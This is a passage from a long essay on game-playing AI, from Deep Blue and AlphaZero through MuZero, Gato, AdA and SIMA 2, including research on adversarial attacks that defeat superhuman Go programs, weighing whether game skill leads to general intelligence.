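Chess programs improved slowly and fairly steadily. Grace (2015), in *The slow traversal of ‘human-level’*, written for the research group AI Impacts, found that they took about four decades to go from beating beginners to beating Kasparov. She estimates that each doubling of hardware adds 30 to 60 Elo points, but doesn't show how she arrived at that range. At 50 points per doubling, a gain of 1,000 points takes 20 doublings, or about a million times as much computing power. At 60 points per doubling it takes about a hundred thousand times as much, and at 30 points about ten billion times as much.

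Playing strength takes so much computation because each extra half-move of search depth multiplies the work by 35 in plain minimax and by about 6 with ideal pruning. Even with ideal pruning, doubling the speed therefore adds about 0.4 of a half-move, and a millionfold increase adds nearly eight.

The match was close enough for one doubling to matter. A score of 3½ out of 6 corresponds to a lead of about 58 Elo points, near the top of Grace's range for a single doubling. Six games are far too few to establish a rating, but the calculation helps explain how McDermott could be so wrong. Programs had been climbing the rating scale for forty years, and nothing in particular happened when one passed the world champion.

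Kasparov observed after the 2018 world championship that a smartphone app can now be stronger than Deep Blue. Phones have improved greatly, but they don't contain Deep Blue's 480 chess chips, so better software must account for much of the gain.

Grace thinks the record of narrow systems suggests that general AI would cross the human range just as slowly, but she gives a reason why it might not. Among humans, brain size correlates with intelligence at about 1/3, and a doubling of brain size is about seven standard deviations. That implies a gain of about two standard deviations in intelligence, which she very roughly converts to 300 Elo points, several times what a chess program gains from twice the hardware. The calculation is flimsy, as she more or less concedes, because it extends a weak correlation among ordinary adults to a brain far larger than any of theirs.

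None of this computing power made Deep Blue better at anything except chess. Its value function scored things like rooks, pawns and king safety, none of which applied outside the game. Davis, writing after the 1996 match, points out that Deep Blue couldn't answer elementary questions about chess, such as "What is checkmate?" or whether a bishop on a black square can ever reach a white one. Running a million times faster would not have helped. For search with a hand-written value function, the gap between a weak chess program and Kasparov was one of degree, but the gap between Deep Blue and general intelligence was one of kind.

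### McCarthy's complaint

John McCarthy, who gave artificial intelligence its name, thought chess could have taught researchers much more than it did. *AI as Sport* (McCarthy, 1997), a review published a month after the match, recalls the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod's remark that chess is the Drosophila of AI, a simple case for studying general principles, as fruit flies are for geneticists. McCarthy complained that computer chess had developed as genetics might have if geneticists had spent their time since 1910 breeding racing fruit flies, producing some science but mainly "very fast fruit flies".

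His evidence was a list of human techniques that chess programmers had either dropped or never managed to reproduce:

- People consider only the promising moves. Early programs did this too, but they sometimes threw out good moves, and from about 1969 programmers got better results by letting the computer examine everything.
- People who have found a move to be bad in one position will dismiss it in a similar position unless something relevant has changed. An early Soviet program did this. Its successors spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times over.
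- People divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, and think about each part before considering how they interact. The programs of 1997 treated every position as a whole.

Alpha-beta search skips only the lines that cannot affect the result, so it cannot replace choosing promising moves. McCarthy later added that Deep Blue did some riskier pruning deep in its search, which made it somewhat selective.

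To show the value of dividing a position into parts, McCarthy imagined "wide chess", played on a board 8 squares by 32. He expected people to play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but programs to be unable to search deeply. If four times the width meant four times as many moves, a search eight half-moves deep would take about 65,000 times as long with plain minimax and 256 times as long with ideal pruning. This arithmetic supports his prediction about programs, but his prediction about people is a guess.

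McCarthy was right that champion-level chess was possible with far less computation than Deep Blue used. He was less accurate about Go. He thought that dividing up the board was "absolutely necessary" and that nobody knew how to make a computer do it well. AlphaGo won without its programmers writing any such procedure, so a network could learn from games whatever division of the board Go requires.

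### Whether chess needed thought

Hofstadter gave up his prediction before Kasparov had lost a match. "My God, I used to think chess required thought," he told the New York Times in February 1996, in an article that The Spokesman-Review reprinted as *Deep Blue Still Stuck In Shallows*. "Now, I realize it doesn't." He still considered Kasparov a deep thinker, but said that a machine could bypass deep thinking, just as an aircraft can fly without flapping its wings. McDermott used the same comparison to reach the opposite conclusion, arguing that denying that Deep Blue really thinks about chess is like denying that an aeroplane really flies.

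Hofstadter chose one of the two responses Shannon had foreseen, which was to narrow the concept of thinking. He moved the boundary of thinking to music and literature, which he said require a soul. The Dish's *An Architect Of A.I* (2013), an extract from a magazine profile, describes how he had drifted out of a field whose researchers wanted machines to perform by any means, while he wanted to know what thinking is. Simon chose the other response and was willing to call what Deep Blue did thinking, though he admitted that he had expected selectivity, not brute force, to produce a champion. He said that people and Deep Blue both combined selection with calculation, in different proportions.

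Hofstadter concluded that chess had never needed general intelligence. One could also conclude that enough compute replaces insight wherever a problem can be searched, which is closer to the lesson Sutton later drew in "The Bitter Lesson". Both conclusions fit the result of the match, but they lead to different expectations. We can infer little about other tasks from a machine's victory if chess was merely a poor test. But if compute replaces insight, machines with enough compute should also solve other searchable problems, however much insight people need to solve them.

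The modest version of Hofstadter's lesson is hard to dispute. Deep Blue played championship chess without general intelligence, so championship chess doesn't require it. The philosopher John Searle went further and called chess mathematically trivial, because both players can see everything and every position has a best move. But Go also has both properties, and the methods that won at chess fell far short of professional play there. Shannon had pointed out that a best move doesn't help anyone who has no practical way to find it.

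Fast search can replace a chess master's sense of which moves deserve attention, but it still needs a way to judge which positions are good. In an experiment that Shannon cites, one master considered 44 positions before choosing a move. Deep Blue searched 36 billion in three minutes, so it could do without the master's selectivity. Its designers took the knowledge of which positions are good from chess books and built it into the chips. At Go, Canaan and colleagues note, people found it difficult to write a good value function at all, and programs reached the top only after they had learned one.

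McDermott rejects a common argument for dismissing Deep Blue, that it searched "blindly" without understanding anything. Any real explanation of intelligence must break it down into steps that are not themselves intelligent, and the firing of a single neuron is as blind as anything in Deep Blue. A grandmaster may work partly by comparing the board with 10,000 remembered positions. We call this insight because the grandmaster is unaware of the comparisons, but it would look laborious if a computer did it. McDermott does think Deep Blue was unintelligent, or at most "a little bit" intelligent, because it was so narrow. That objection is better because it would still hold if Deep Blue had chosen its moves exactly as Kasparov did.

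### Decisions that search cannot reach

Most decisions outside games lack the features that made Deep Blue possible. Someone deciding whether to move to another city for a job has no rulebook listing the available actions and their consequences. Gerald Tesauro, who wrote a strong backgammon program at IBM in the early 1990s, suggested applying his method to robot control and financial trading. Canaan and colleagues report that he also warned that scarce data and the lack of a forward model, which is a way to compute what an action leads to, might limit its success there. A chess program has a perfect forward model, but errors in a real-world forecast compound with every step.

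There is also no agreed way to score the outcome of a decision like moving to another city. Chess programmers who disagreed about how much an isolated pawn weakens a position could see which version of the program won more games, but a move has no final result that settles how much pay is worth the loss of nearby friends. Searching further with a poor value function can also lead to worse choices, because the program picks the line with the highest score, which may be the line whose score is most inflated. In Shannon's example, a program that stops searching just after White has captured a queen counts White as a queen ahead, even if Black is about to take a queen back.

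A game can have too many options for exhaustive search even when its rules are known. Canaan and colleagues cite an estimate that a player of StarCraft, a real-time war game, has about 10^50 possible actions at each step, compared with about 300 in Go. A program running at Deep Blue's speed would need over 10^34 years to look one step ahead, and twenty more doublings of hardware speed would reduce that to about 10^28 years. DeepMind's AlphaStar nonetheless beat two professional StarCraft players, using reinforcement learning to learn which few actions to consider instead of trying them all.

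## AlphaZero and MuZero: one learning method for many games

AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself, unlike Deep Blue, whose knowledge of the game came from books. DeepMind announced the program in late 2017 and used the same learning algorithm for chess, shogi (Japanese chess) and Go.

DeepMind developed a single learning method for many games in steps, each of which removed something that people had supplied. AlphaGo, which first learned from human games, beat Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. According to Plaat, experts at the time thought grandmaster-level play was at least ten years away. AlphaGo Zero learned without human games. AlphaZero also dropped tricks that suit only Go, such as turning one training position into eight by rotating and reflecting the board. In 2019 MuZero learned to plan ahead without a copy of the rules.

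### How AlphaZero chooses a move

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network takes a position s and returns a policy p and a value v. The policy assigns probabilities to moves as an initial estimate of which are worth searching, and the value estimates the outcome for the player to move, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) describes the chess version. The network's input is a stack of 119 grids of 8 × 8 squares, most of which mark where one player has one type of piece. Its policy covers 4,672 conceivable moves, and the program sets the probability of illegal ones to zero.

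The search is a form of Monte Carlo tree search, but the network guides the sampling, which in earlier Go programs was random. The program builds a tree of positions, adding one with each simulation. A simulation starts from the position on the board and follows moves through the tree until it reaches a position not yet in it. The network evaluates that position, and the program uses the result to update its averages for the moves that led there. In training, AlphaZero ran 800 simulations before each move.

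Within a simulation, the program has to decide which move to follow at each position. Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, the paper that introduced MuZero, print the rule, with constants for board games that they took from AlphaZero. The program follows the move a with the highest score:

score = Q(s,a) + k × P(s,a) × √N(s) / (1 + N(s,a))

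- Q(s,a) is the average result of the earlier simulations that played a from s, on a scale from 0 (loss) to 1 (win).
- P(s,a) is the probability that the network's policy gives to a.
- N(s,a) is the number of earlier simulations that played a from s, and N(s) is the total for all moves from s.
- k equals 1.25 + ln((N(s) + 19,653)/19,652), so it stays close to 1.25 until N(s) runs into the thousands.

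The first term favours moves that have done well so far. The second is a bonus for moves that the network gives a high probability and the search has rarely tried. Suppose a position has three legal moves and the program has run 100 simulations through it, so √N(s) = 10 and k ≈ 1.255.

| Move | P | N | Q | Bonus | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 70 | 0.55 | 0.106 | 0.656 |
| B | 0.3 | 26 | 0.50 | 0.139 | 0.639 |
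| C | 0.1 | 4 | 0.45 | 0.251 | 0.701 |

The next simulation follows C, although C has the worst average, because four tries give little evidence of its value. If that simulation ends in a position worth only 0.30, C's average falls to (4 × 0.45 + 0.30)/5 = 0.42 and its score to 0.630. The program then returns to A, which has the highest score, 0.657. If the position is instead worth 0.80, C's average rises to 0.52 and the program tries C again.

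After the simulations, the program plays the move with the most visits. In training, it often picks moves in proportion to their visits instead, so that its games are more varied.

Q is an average, while Deep Blue's minimax search takes the best or worst value at every level. Silver and colleagues suggest that this is why a neural network worked so well. A network's estimates contain occasional large errors, and minimax tends to pass the largest error up to the move it is choosing. The errors largely cancel in an average over thousands of positions.

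### How the games train the network

After a game, every position in it becomes a training example. The program knows how the simulations were distributed over the moves in that position (π) and how the game ended for the player to move (z, which is −1, 0 or +1). It then adjusts the network to reduce the loss:

l = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) ln p(a) + c‖θ‖²

The first term is the squared error of the predicted result. The second, summed over all moves a, is smallest when the network's policy p matches the search's distribution π. The third discourages extreme values of θ, the network's adjustable numbers. It multiplies the sum of their squares, ‖θ‖², by a small constant c.

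If the network gave v = 0.1 in the position above and the player to move went on to win, the first term is (1 − 0.1)² = 0.81. If the search ended with 70% of its visits on A, 20% on B and 10% on C, the second term is −(0.7 ln 0.6 + 0.2 ln 0.3 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.829. Changing the network's policy to 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 would reduce this term to about 0.802, its minimum.

The search usually finds better moves than the network suggests on its own, so training the network to imitate the search improves it. The next search then starts from better suggestions and finds even better moves. The network's moves are random at first, but the rules still determine who won each game. Its value estimates therefore become reliable first for positions near the end of the game, and then for progressively earlier ones.

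### The results of 2017 and 2018

*A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go*, by Silver, Hubert and colleagues, presented the final results in *Science* in December 2018. The team trained AlphaZero separately for each game and matched it against one of the strongest programs of the time.

| Game | Training time | Opponent | AlphaZero's result |
|---|---|---|---|
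| Chess | 9 hours | Stockfish | 155 wins, 839 draws, 6 losses |
| Shogi | 12 hours | Elmo | won 91.2% of games |
| Go | 13 days | AlphaGo Zero | won 61% of games |

The training times are short because DeepMind used so much hardware. It used 5,000 of Google's specialized AI chips, called TPUs, to generate games and 16 newer ones to train the network. Nine hours on 5,000 chips is equivalent to about five years on one. The 2017 chess run took 44 million games, about 200 times as many as a person would play in 60 years at ten games a day.

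AlphaZero examined about 60,000 chess positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish and 200 million for Deep Blue. It beat Stockfish even with a tenth of the thinking time. Its learned policy made its search selective, a quality McCarthy had found lacking in the chess programs of 1997.

AlphaZero lost only six of the 1,000 chess games, but its score of 574.5 corresponds to a lead of only about 52 Elo points. Deep Blue's narrow win over Kasparov implied roughly the same lead, though from far fewer games. Draws are so common in top-level chess that even a much better player can't build a large lead.

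### What MuZero learned for itself

AlphaZero's search used the rules to work out the position after each move, exclude illegal moves and recognize the end of the game. MuZero replaced all of this with a learned model made of three functions. The first turns what the program observes, such as a Go board or recent frames of a video game, into a hidden state, a large array of numbers. The second takes a hidden state and a possible action and returns the next hidden state and a predicted reward. The third gives a policy and a value for any hidden state, as AlphaZero's network does for a board. The search runs much as before, but through hidden states instead of board positions.

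To train the model, the program takes a stretch of a recorded game and applies the second function five times, using the actions the player took. At each step it compares the predicted reward with the real one, the predicted value with the later result, and the predicted policy with the search's distribution. The loss adds up these errors, and it doesn't require the hidden state to look like a board or to contain enough information to reconstruct one.

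In Go, MuZero slightly exceeded AlphaZero's strength with a smaller network. It also matched AlphaZero, which was given the rules, in searches about a hundred times longer than those used in MuZero's training. Schrittwieser and colleagues then trained a separate MuZero network for each of 57 Atari video games, a standard benchmark on which planning programs had done badly. On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, MuZero's median score was 2,041%. It beat the best previous program in 42 of the games.

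This was a gain in generality, since one algorithm now covered both Go and Pac-Man. But MuZero's world model is narrow. It only has to keep what helps predict rewards, values and moves for one goal. A person who has learned how a video game works can pursue a different goal in it, such as finishing with the lowest possible score. MuZero's model might lack the information needed for that goal.

### Russell's list

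In his 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the computer scientist Stuart Russell sorts the problems an AI system might face by a handful of features. Board games are at the easy end of most of these features, while driving is at the hard end of nearly all. The last column of the table shows how much of each difference MuZero removed.

| Feature | Go | Much of the real world | After MuZero |
|---|---|---|---|
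| What the player can see | everything | only part | mostly left |
| States and actions | separate and countable | often continuous | left for actions |
| Other agents | one opponent | none, one or many | partly removed |
| Effects of an action | certain | uncertain | left |
| Rules | known | often unknown | removed |
| Time to decide | the game waits | often short | left |
| Length of the task | a few hundred moves | sometimes very long | partly removed |

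Schrittwieser and colleagues acknowledge several of these limits. They did not address games with hidden information, such as poker. Their model predicts a single next state for each action, and they left chance events for later work. In Atari, MuZero chose from 18 actions, whereas a driver can turn a steering wheel by any amount. MuZero only partly removes the limit in the third row. It can play without an opponent, but neither Go nor the Atari games require it to deal with many agents whose interests partly overlap.

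MuZero gave little weight to distant rewards, even though an Atari game could last 30 minutes, or about 27,000 decisions. It multiplied a reward's value by 0.997 for each decision of delay, so a reward 1,000 decisions away, a little over a minute of play, counted for about 5% of its full value. In Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to get through a long series of obstacles before scoring at all, MuZero scored 0 and the human tester scored 4,753. Its average score over 57 games doesn't show this failure, because scoring a hundred times as much as a person at one game makes up for scoring nothing at several others.

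The need to be given the rules is the one difference that MuZero clearly removed, but removing it depended on unlimited play of the real game. MuZero's main Atari runs used 20 billion frames per game, about ten and a half years of continuous play. A version that needed less data used 200 million frames, a little over five weeks of play, and reached a median of 731%. Few tasks outside a computer allow even that much practice without risk, because mistakes such as crashing a car can't be undone.

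### Scaling laws on a Hex board

AlphaZero also let researchers test whether skill at a game improves predictably with compute, as a language model's loss does. *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games* (Jones, 2021) used Hex, in which two players take turns placing pieces and the first to connect their two sides of the board wins. Hex can be played on a board of any size, so Jones could vary the game's difficulty as well as the network's size. He trained about 200 networks on boards from 3 × 3 to 9 × 9 and had their saved versions play some 700 million games against each other.

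On every board, the program played no better than random until it had a minimum amount of training compute. Its strength then rose by about 500 Elo points for every tenfold increase in compute, until it played perfectly. Doubling the compute therefore adds about 150 points, which Jones estimates gives the program about a two-thirds chance of beating an opponent with half its compute. The compute needed for perfect play grew sevenfold with each extra row and column. Results from small boards predicted those on larger ones well, so a researcher could estimate the compute needed for a 9 × 9 player without training one.

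Jones had wondered whether performance would jump at some point, which might have meant that a network had found a key insight. He found no jumps, but said this might be specific to Hex because its rules are simple. According to *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024), Neumann and Gros later found similar scaling laws for Connect Four and Pentago, for network size as well as compute.

Search and learning are partly interchangeable within one game. On the 9 × 9 board, a program given ten times the training compute could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search.

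These results strongly support the claim that more compute brings predictable gains, and they extend it from predicting text to winning games. They also show that the claim implies little about generality. A sevenfold increase in compute allows perfect play on a slightly larger Hex board, and every point on Jones's curves measures play at Hex alone. The curves end at perfect play because a player cannot do better.

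### A general algorithm and a narrow network

"AlphaZero" refers to both a learning algorithm and the networks it trained, and only the algorithm is general. The algorithm worked for three games with almost the same settings, but it trained a separate network for each game, and no network could take another's input. The chess network takes 119 grids of 8 × 8 as input and has outputs for 4,672 moves, while the Go network takes 17 grids of 19 × 19 and has outputs for 362.

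DeepMind retrained AlphaZero even for small changes to the rules of chess. In *Assessing Game Balance with AlphaZero*, Tomašev, Paquet and colleagues (2020) worked with the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik to explore how nine variants of chess would play. In one, players could not castle (a special move that shelters the king behind a rook) during the first ten moves. In others, pawns could move sideways or players could capture their own pieces. For each variant, the researchers started from a random network and trained it for a million steps.

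They did this to compare the variants fairly, so the study does not prove that the ordinary chess network would have played them badly. With castling banned for ten moves, many positions would resemble those in its training games, and the search would apply the new rules. Sideways pawn moves would probably be harder because of the selection rule. If the network gives such a move a probability of 0.0001, because none of its training games allowed one, the move's bonus after 800 simulations is only about 0.004, and the search would almost never try it. A human player would need one sentence of explanation to start considering sideways pawn moves, although playing them well would take practice.

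DeepMind acknowledged this limitation. In *AlphaZero*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2018) say that mastering three games with one algorithm was an important step, but they describe AI systems of the time as "often failing when presented with even slightly modified tasks".

Whether AlphaZero was more general than Deep Blue therefore depends on what we count as the system. If we count only the trained network, AlphaZero was as narrow as Deep Blue. If we count the algorithm and the thousands of chips it ran on, AlphaZero could become competent at a new board game in hours or days, given only the rules. Deep Blue's programmers would have needed to write a new value function and design new chips. The gap with general intelligence did shrink in this second sense. But AlphaZero learned shogi without using anything it had learned from chess, whereas a person who knows one board game usually finds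 the next one easier.

### Yudkowsky and Hanson on AlphaGo Zero

In October 2017, two months before AlphaZero appeared, Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, and Robin Hanson, an economist, argued online over whether AlphaGo Zero was evidence about general AI. They had disagreed since 2008 about whether a single AI project could suddenly pull far ahead of the rest of the world. Yudkowsky thought a few improvements in basic design could matter a great deal. Hanson expected general AI to require a huge stock of knowledge and specialized software, which many organizations would build up over time.

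Yudkowsky pointed out that people had been accumulating knowledge of Go for centuries, and that AlphaGo Zero played better because it discarded all of it. It reached that level within days, with a simpler design than AlphaGo's. If the need for accumulated human knowledge was going to slow AI progress, it did not do so in Go.

Hanson replied that computer science has had simple, general and superhuman tools for decades. Programs sort lists far better than people do, and linear regression, a basic statistical method, predicts better than people in many fields, yet nobody takes either as a sign that general AI is close. Most useful software combines many such tools in complicated ways, and the details matter more than any one tool. He considered AlphaGo Zero an excellent new tool but saw no reason to think it was the last one needed, or nearly the last.

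AlphaZero soon strengthened Yudkowsky's point by repeating the result in chess and shogi. But all three games let a program generate unlimited experience and score it without error, and human knowledge is easiest to replace under those conditions. GPT-3, which was far broader, learned from human writing, whereas AlphaGo Zero had shown that human data was unnecessary for Go. To that extent, Hanson was right that accumulated knowledge matters. But GPT-3 learned it through one simple training objective, without a separate tool for each subject, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected.

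### Beating a superhuman Go program by playing badly

Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, tested whether a program that beats every human at Go has understood the game. They used KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, which learned by self-play in the style of AlphaZero. They froze a copy of KataGo and trained a second program, the adversary, purely to beat it. The adversary made ordinary legal moves, but its search could use KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies.

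The first adversary was trained with 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo, and it won 99.9% of its games against KataGo playing without search. It won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used in computer Go. The researchers blocked this trick and trained another adversary, which found a more interesting strategy.

In Go, a player captures a connected group of stones by occupying all the empty points next to it. The new adversary got KataGo to form a ring of stones around a small group and then slowly surrounded the ring. KataGo defended too late and lost the entire ring. The adversary won 95.7% of games against the patched KataGo when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, a setting at which KataGo is much stronger than any human. It still won 72% of games against the original version at ten million positions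 per move.

This adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and professionals beat amateurs, but amateurs easily beat the adversary. Elo ratings can't represent such a cycle, because they assume that each player's strength fits on one scale. KataGo's rating is a fair summary of its results against ordinary opponents but a very misleading guide to its results against this one. The attack also worked on other superhuman programs without further training, and human experts learned to use it to win without a computer's help.

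Two years later, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, examined three defences:

- KataGo's developer had added positions from the attack to its training games. The program no longer lost to the original adversary, but a retrained one, which formed larger rings, won 56% of games even when KataGo examined 65,536 positions per move. Another adversary found a new trick that had nothing to do with rings.
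- The researchers alternated between training KataGo against the latest adversary and training the adversary against the latest KataGo, for nine rounds. A fresh adversary, trained with less than 5% of the defender's compute, then won 81% of games against it at 512 positions per move.
- They trained a professional-level Go program on a different type of neural network, a vision transformer, in case the original type was at fault. Ring attacks beat that one too.

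Most of the successful attacks were variations on the ring, differing in its size, its position and the stones inside it. People find these differences trivial, and a novice who has heard the explanation can defend against all of them. The programs learned to handle the many examples they trained on, but did not learn the general rule that a ring of stones can be captured like any other group. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play is the cause, because a program that plays only against copies of itself may learn a way of judging whether groups are safe that works in its own games but fails badly elsewhere.

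The comparison with people isn't entirely fair. KataGo's copy was frozen, and the adversary could practise on it without limit. Perhaps a human champion who could not learn from defeat, and whose reactions an opponent could look up in advance, would have absurd weaknesses too. The defences also helped somewhat, by making the attacks require more resources and work less reliably against deep search. But a real champion would notice after a game or two that rings were being captured, and would play differently.

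The experiments matter to the argument about scale because they are a clear case of the shortcut learning that Mitchell described. KataGo far exceeded human strength but kept its shortcut, so more skill at a task does not necessarily bring the concepts that people use for it. But KataGo never had varied training data. Its training games came almost entirely from one player, and even KataGo's developer started only a few tenths of a percent of them from positions with rings. Believers in scale claim that shortcuts disappear when the data become varied enough, and a program that plays one game against itself is a poor test of that claim.

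## Training one model on many games, and whether the skill carries over

If varied training produces general skill, a network trained on hundreds of different games should also do better at games it was not trained on.

The General Video Game AI competition, which started in 2014, was an early test of this kind of breadth. The organisers wrote many small arcade games in a common description language and kept some of them secret until the test. In the main contest, though, each program could use a forward model to simulate the results of its moves, and the strongest entries chose moves by tree search. Like minimax, these programs were general only in that the same search procedure could be applied to any game with such a model.

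### One network for 604 tasks

MuZero used the same algorithm for every game but trained a separate network for each. Gato, which DeepMind announced in May 2022, used one set of weights to play Atari games, control simulated robots and a real robot arm, caption images and hold conversations. *A Generalist Agent* (Reed, Żołna and colleagues, 2022) reports that Gato was trained on 604 tasks. DeepMind kept the network to 1.18 billion parameters so that it could control a robot in real time.

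Gato works like a language model, but it handles images and actions as well as words. It turns nearly everything into tokens, which are whole numbers. Pieces of words use the numbers from 0 to 31,999. For a continuous quantity, such as the force at a robot's joint, the program compresses the value to a range from −1 to 1, then divides that range into 1,024 steps, numbered from 32,000 upwards. A compressed value of 0.5 becomes token 32,768. Button presses use numbers below 1,024, which also stand for pieces of words, so the network has to use context to distinguish them. Images go in as patches of 16 × 16 pixels. In training, the network predicts the next token, and the loss counts only its predictions of words and actions. In play, it predicts an action, the game carries it out, and the program adds the new screen to the sequence.

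For the games and simulations, Gato learned by imitating reinforcement learning agents that each specialised in a single task. On a scale where random play scores 0% and the specialist scores 100%, Gato scored above 50% on more than 450 tasks. It matched or beat the average human at 23 Atari games, but a network of the same size trained only on Atari beat the average human at 44 of 51. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato would close this gap. The gap may also exist because Gato trained less on Atari, which made up only about a fifth of its training data.

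To test whether this breadth helped with new tasks, the team kept four tasks out of the training data. Gato could not learn them from a demonstration in its prompt, because its memory held only 1,024 tokens, which sometimes covered just a few moments of play. The team instead took a version with 364 million parameters, trained it further on a small number of demonstrations of each task, and compared it with networks that had earlier trained on less data or none.

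| New task | What earlier training contributed |
|---|---|
| Swinging up a pole on a cart | Training on everything helped most; text and images alone gave no benefit |
| Assembling parts with a simulated robot arm | Training on everything helped most, by a smaller margin; text and images alone did harm |
| Collecting apples in a 3D world | Other tasks in the same 3D world were enough; text and images alone also helped |
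| Atari boxing | Nothing helped, including other Atari games |

A network that had trained on dozens of Atari games learned boxing no better than one that started from scratch, and perhaps slightly worse. This is evidence against the idea that skill accumulates from game to game. Reed and colleagues think boxing looks too different from the other data. They also cite earlier work by Rusu and colleagues, who found transfer between Atari games difficult because the pictures, controls and strategies all differ.

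Gato did better when the new task was close to an old one. All its robot data showed a red block being stacked on a blue one. After 500 demonstrations of stacking a blue block on a green one, it succeeded in 60% of attempts, while a network trained only on the new task succeeded in 0.5%.

### "The game is over"

Nando de Freitas, one of Gato's senior authors, went much further, writing on Twitter that it was "all about scale now" and that the game was over. He thought the remaining work was to make such models bigger, safer and more efficient, and to give them smarter memory and more kinds of data.

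Gary Marcus, a psychologist and long-standing critic of neural networks, replied that more scale would not make such systems reliable. Gato's captions were easy to criticize. Its captions for one baseball photograph described a player pitching, a man throwing a ball at a pitcher, and a batter with a catcher in the dirt. *Retrospectives on the Embodied AI Workshop* (2022), a review of research on agents that act through a real or simulated body, judged that Gato did not yet fully benefit from sharing one network between tasks.

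De Freitas had some evidence that scale helps. Reed and colleagues trained networks of 79 million, 364 million and 1.18 billion parameters, and performance rose with size for the same amount of data. Larger networks also needed fewer demonstrations to adapt to new block shapes. But the first result concerns tasks from the training set, and the second concerns a task closely related to one of them. The boxing experiment used only one size of network, so it can't show whether a larger one would have done better. His list also includes improvements other than scale, such as smarter memory, which could well require a new design.

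Nobody seems to have tested his claim by building a much larger Gato. *RoboCat* (2023) applied the idea to robot arms, using one network to perform 141 variations of its training tasks. A smaller version showed that the harder simulated tasks needed a large enough network. Nearly three years after Gato's release, *Making Universal Policies Universal* (2025) still called it the policy trained on the most diverse set of decision-making tasks. According to that paper, training a general policy from scratch takes so much computation that researchers began building on models already pretrained on text and images.

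### Learning to experiment

In January 2023, DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team trained its Adaptive Agent, or AdA, on a huge family of related tasks rather than hundreds of unrelated ones. *Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (2023) describes a simulated 3D world with more than 10^40 possible tasks. Each task has a goal, a layout and some rules about objects. One rule might be that when a yellow sphere comes near a black cube, both disappear and a purple cube takes their place. The designers can hide all or part of a rule, so that the agent has to discover it by trying things out.

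AdA gets several attempts at each task, and each attempt lasts between 10 and 40 seconds. The world resets between attempts but the agent's memory does not, so it can use the first attempt to find out which objects combine and a later one to reach the goal quickly. Reinforcement learning adjusts the network's weights over a vast number of such tasks, rewarding any use of memory that improves later attempts. After training, the weights stay fixed, and the agent adapts to a new task purely through what it remembers, much as GPT-3 picked up a task from examples in its prompt.

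Most random tasks are either far too easy or far too hard, so the program chooses training tasks at the edge of what AdA can do. As one check, it compares AdA with an agent that does nothing, which helps weed out tasks that offer nothing to learn.

The largest versions of AdA had over 500 million parameters. The team reports that AdA adapted to hand-written tasks it had never seen within minutes, about as quickly as trained human players. It improved with a larger network, a longer memory and a richer set of training tasks. This is the best evidence in the DeepMind work that variety produces a general skill, in this case running small experiments and acting on the results.

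AdA adapts quickly only after very long training. The first phase took four billion steps, which is about 17 years of play at its rate of 7.5 observations a second. All 10^40 tasks also use the same kinds of objects, controls and physics. AdA learned to find out which rules apply within that world, but the tests did not measure whether it would explore sensibly in an Atari game. The network's design mattered as well as scale. A plain recurrent network, an older design that carries forward a running summary of the past, failed to adapt in these tasks, while networks that could look back at particular moments succeeded.

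### SIMA 2 starts from a language model

By 2025 DeepMind no longer expected games alone to give an agent broad abilities. Its agent SIMA 2 succeeded one from 2024 that obeyed simple commands in video games. To make it, the SIMA Team took Google's language model Gemini Flash-Lite, whose size Google does not publish, and trained it further on play. The agent sees the same screen as a human player and writes its actions as text, which a program converts into key presses and mouse movements (*SIMA 2*, 2025). It trained on three research environments and seven commercial games, including No Man's Sky, Valheim and Goat Simulator 3. Most of the training data consisted of recordings of people playing. The team then used reinforcement learning on tasks whose success a program could verify.

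In those games, SIMA 2 succeeded about twice as often as its predecessor and came close to experienced human players. The comparison slightly favors SIMA 2, because people had to meet the same time limits, some as short as three seconds, and did better without them. SIMA 2 was still clearly worse than people at combat and gathering resources.

Some of SIMA 2's abilities can only have come from the language model. Its gameplay training data was all in English, yet it follows instructions in French, German and Mandarin, and reads an axe emoji followed by a tree emoji as a request to chop down a tree. Told to go to the house coloured like a ripe tomato, it infers that it should look for a red one. The first SIMA learned language from labels on recorded gameplay and was limited to the words in those labels.

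The team also tested SIMA 2 on games kept out of its training, and reports that the agent generalised robustly to them. The team measured its performance on two of these games, Minecraft and ASKA. Minecraft is a weak test of how the agent handles an unfamiliar game, since the web is full of text about it and Gemini's training data will have included a good deal of that. ASKA, a Viking survival game, is a better test because it came out only in June 2024, although gathering wood, crafting tools and using menus work much as they do in the training games.

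Training on games can weaken a model's general skills as well as add to them. The SIMA 2 team found that they had to keep mixing Gemini's original, non-game data into the training, or the model would lose some of its ability to reason and hold a conversation. General knowledge in SIMA 2 transferred mainly from text to games, but the case for games as a source of general intelligence needs transfer from games to general skills.

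### From Snake to geometry problems

In 2025, several research groups each trained a language model on games and then tested it on something else, to see whether the skill carried over. In *Play to Generalize*, Xie, Ma and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model that can read images, on two games. In Snake, two snakes compete for apples on a 10 × 10 grid, and the model has to name the best and the worst next move. In Rotation, the model sees two views of an object and says whether the object has turned by 90° or 180°. The researchers rewarded correct answers through reinforcement learning, using 36,000 examples of each game and no mathematics problems.

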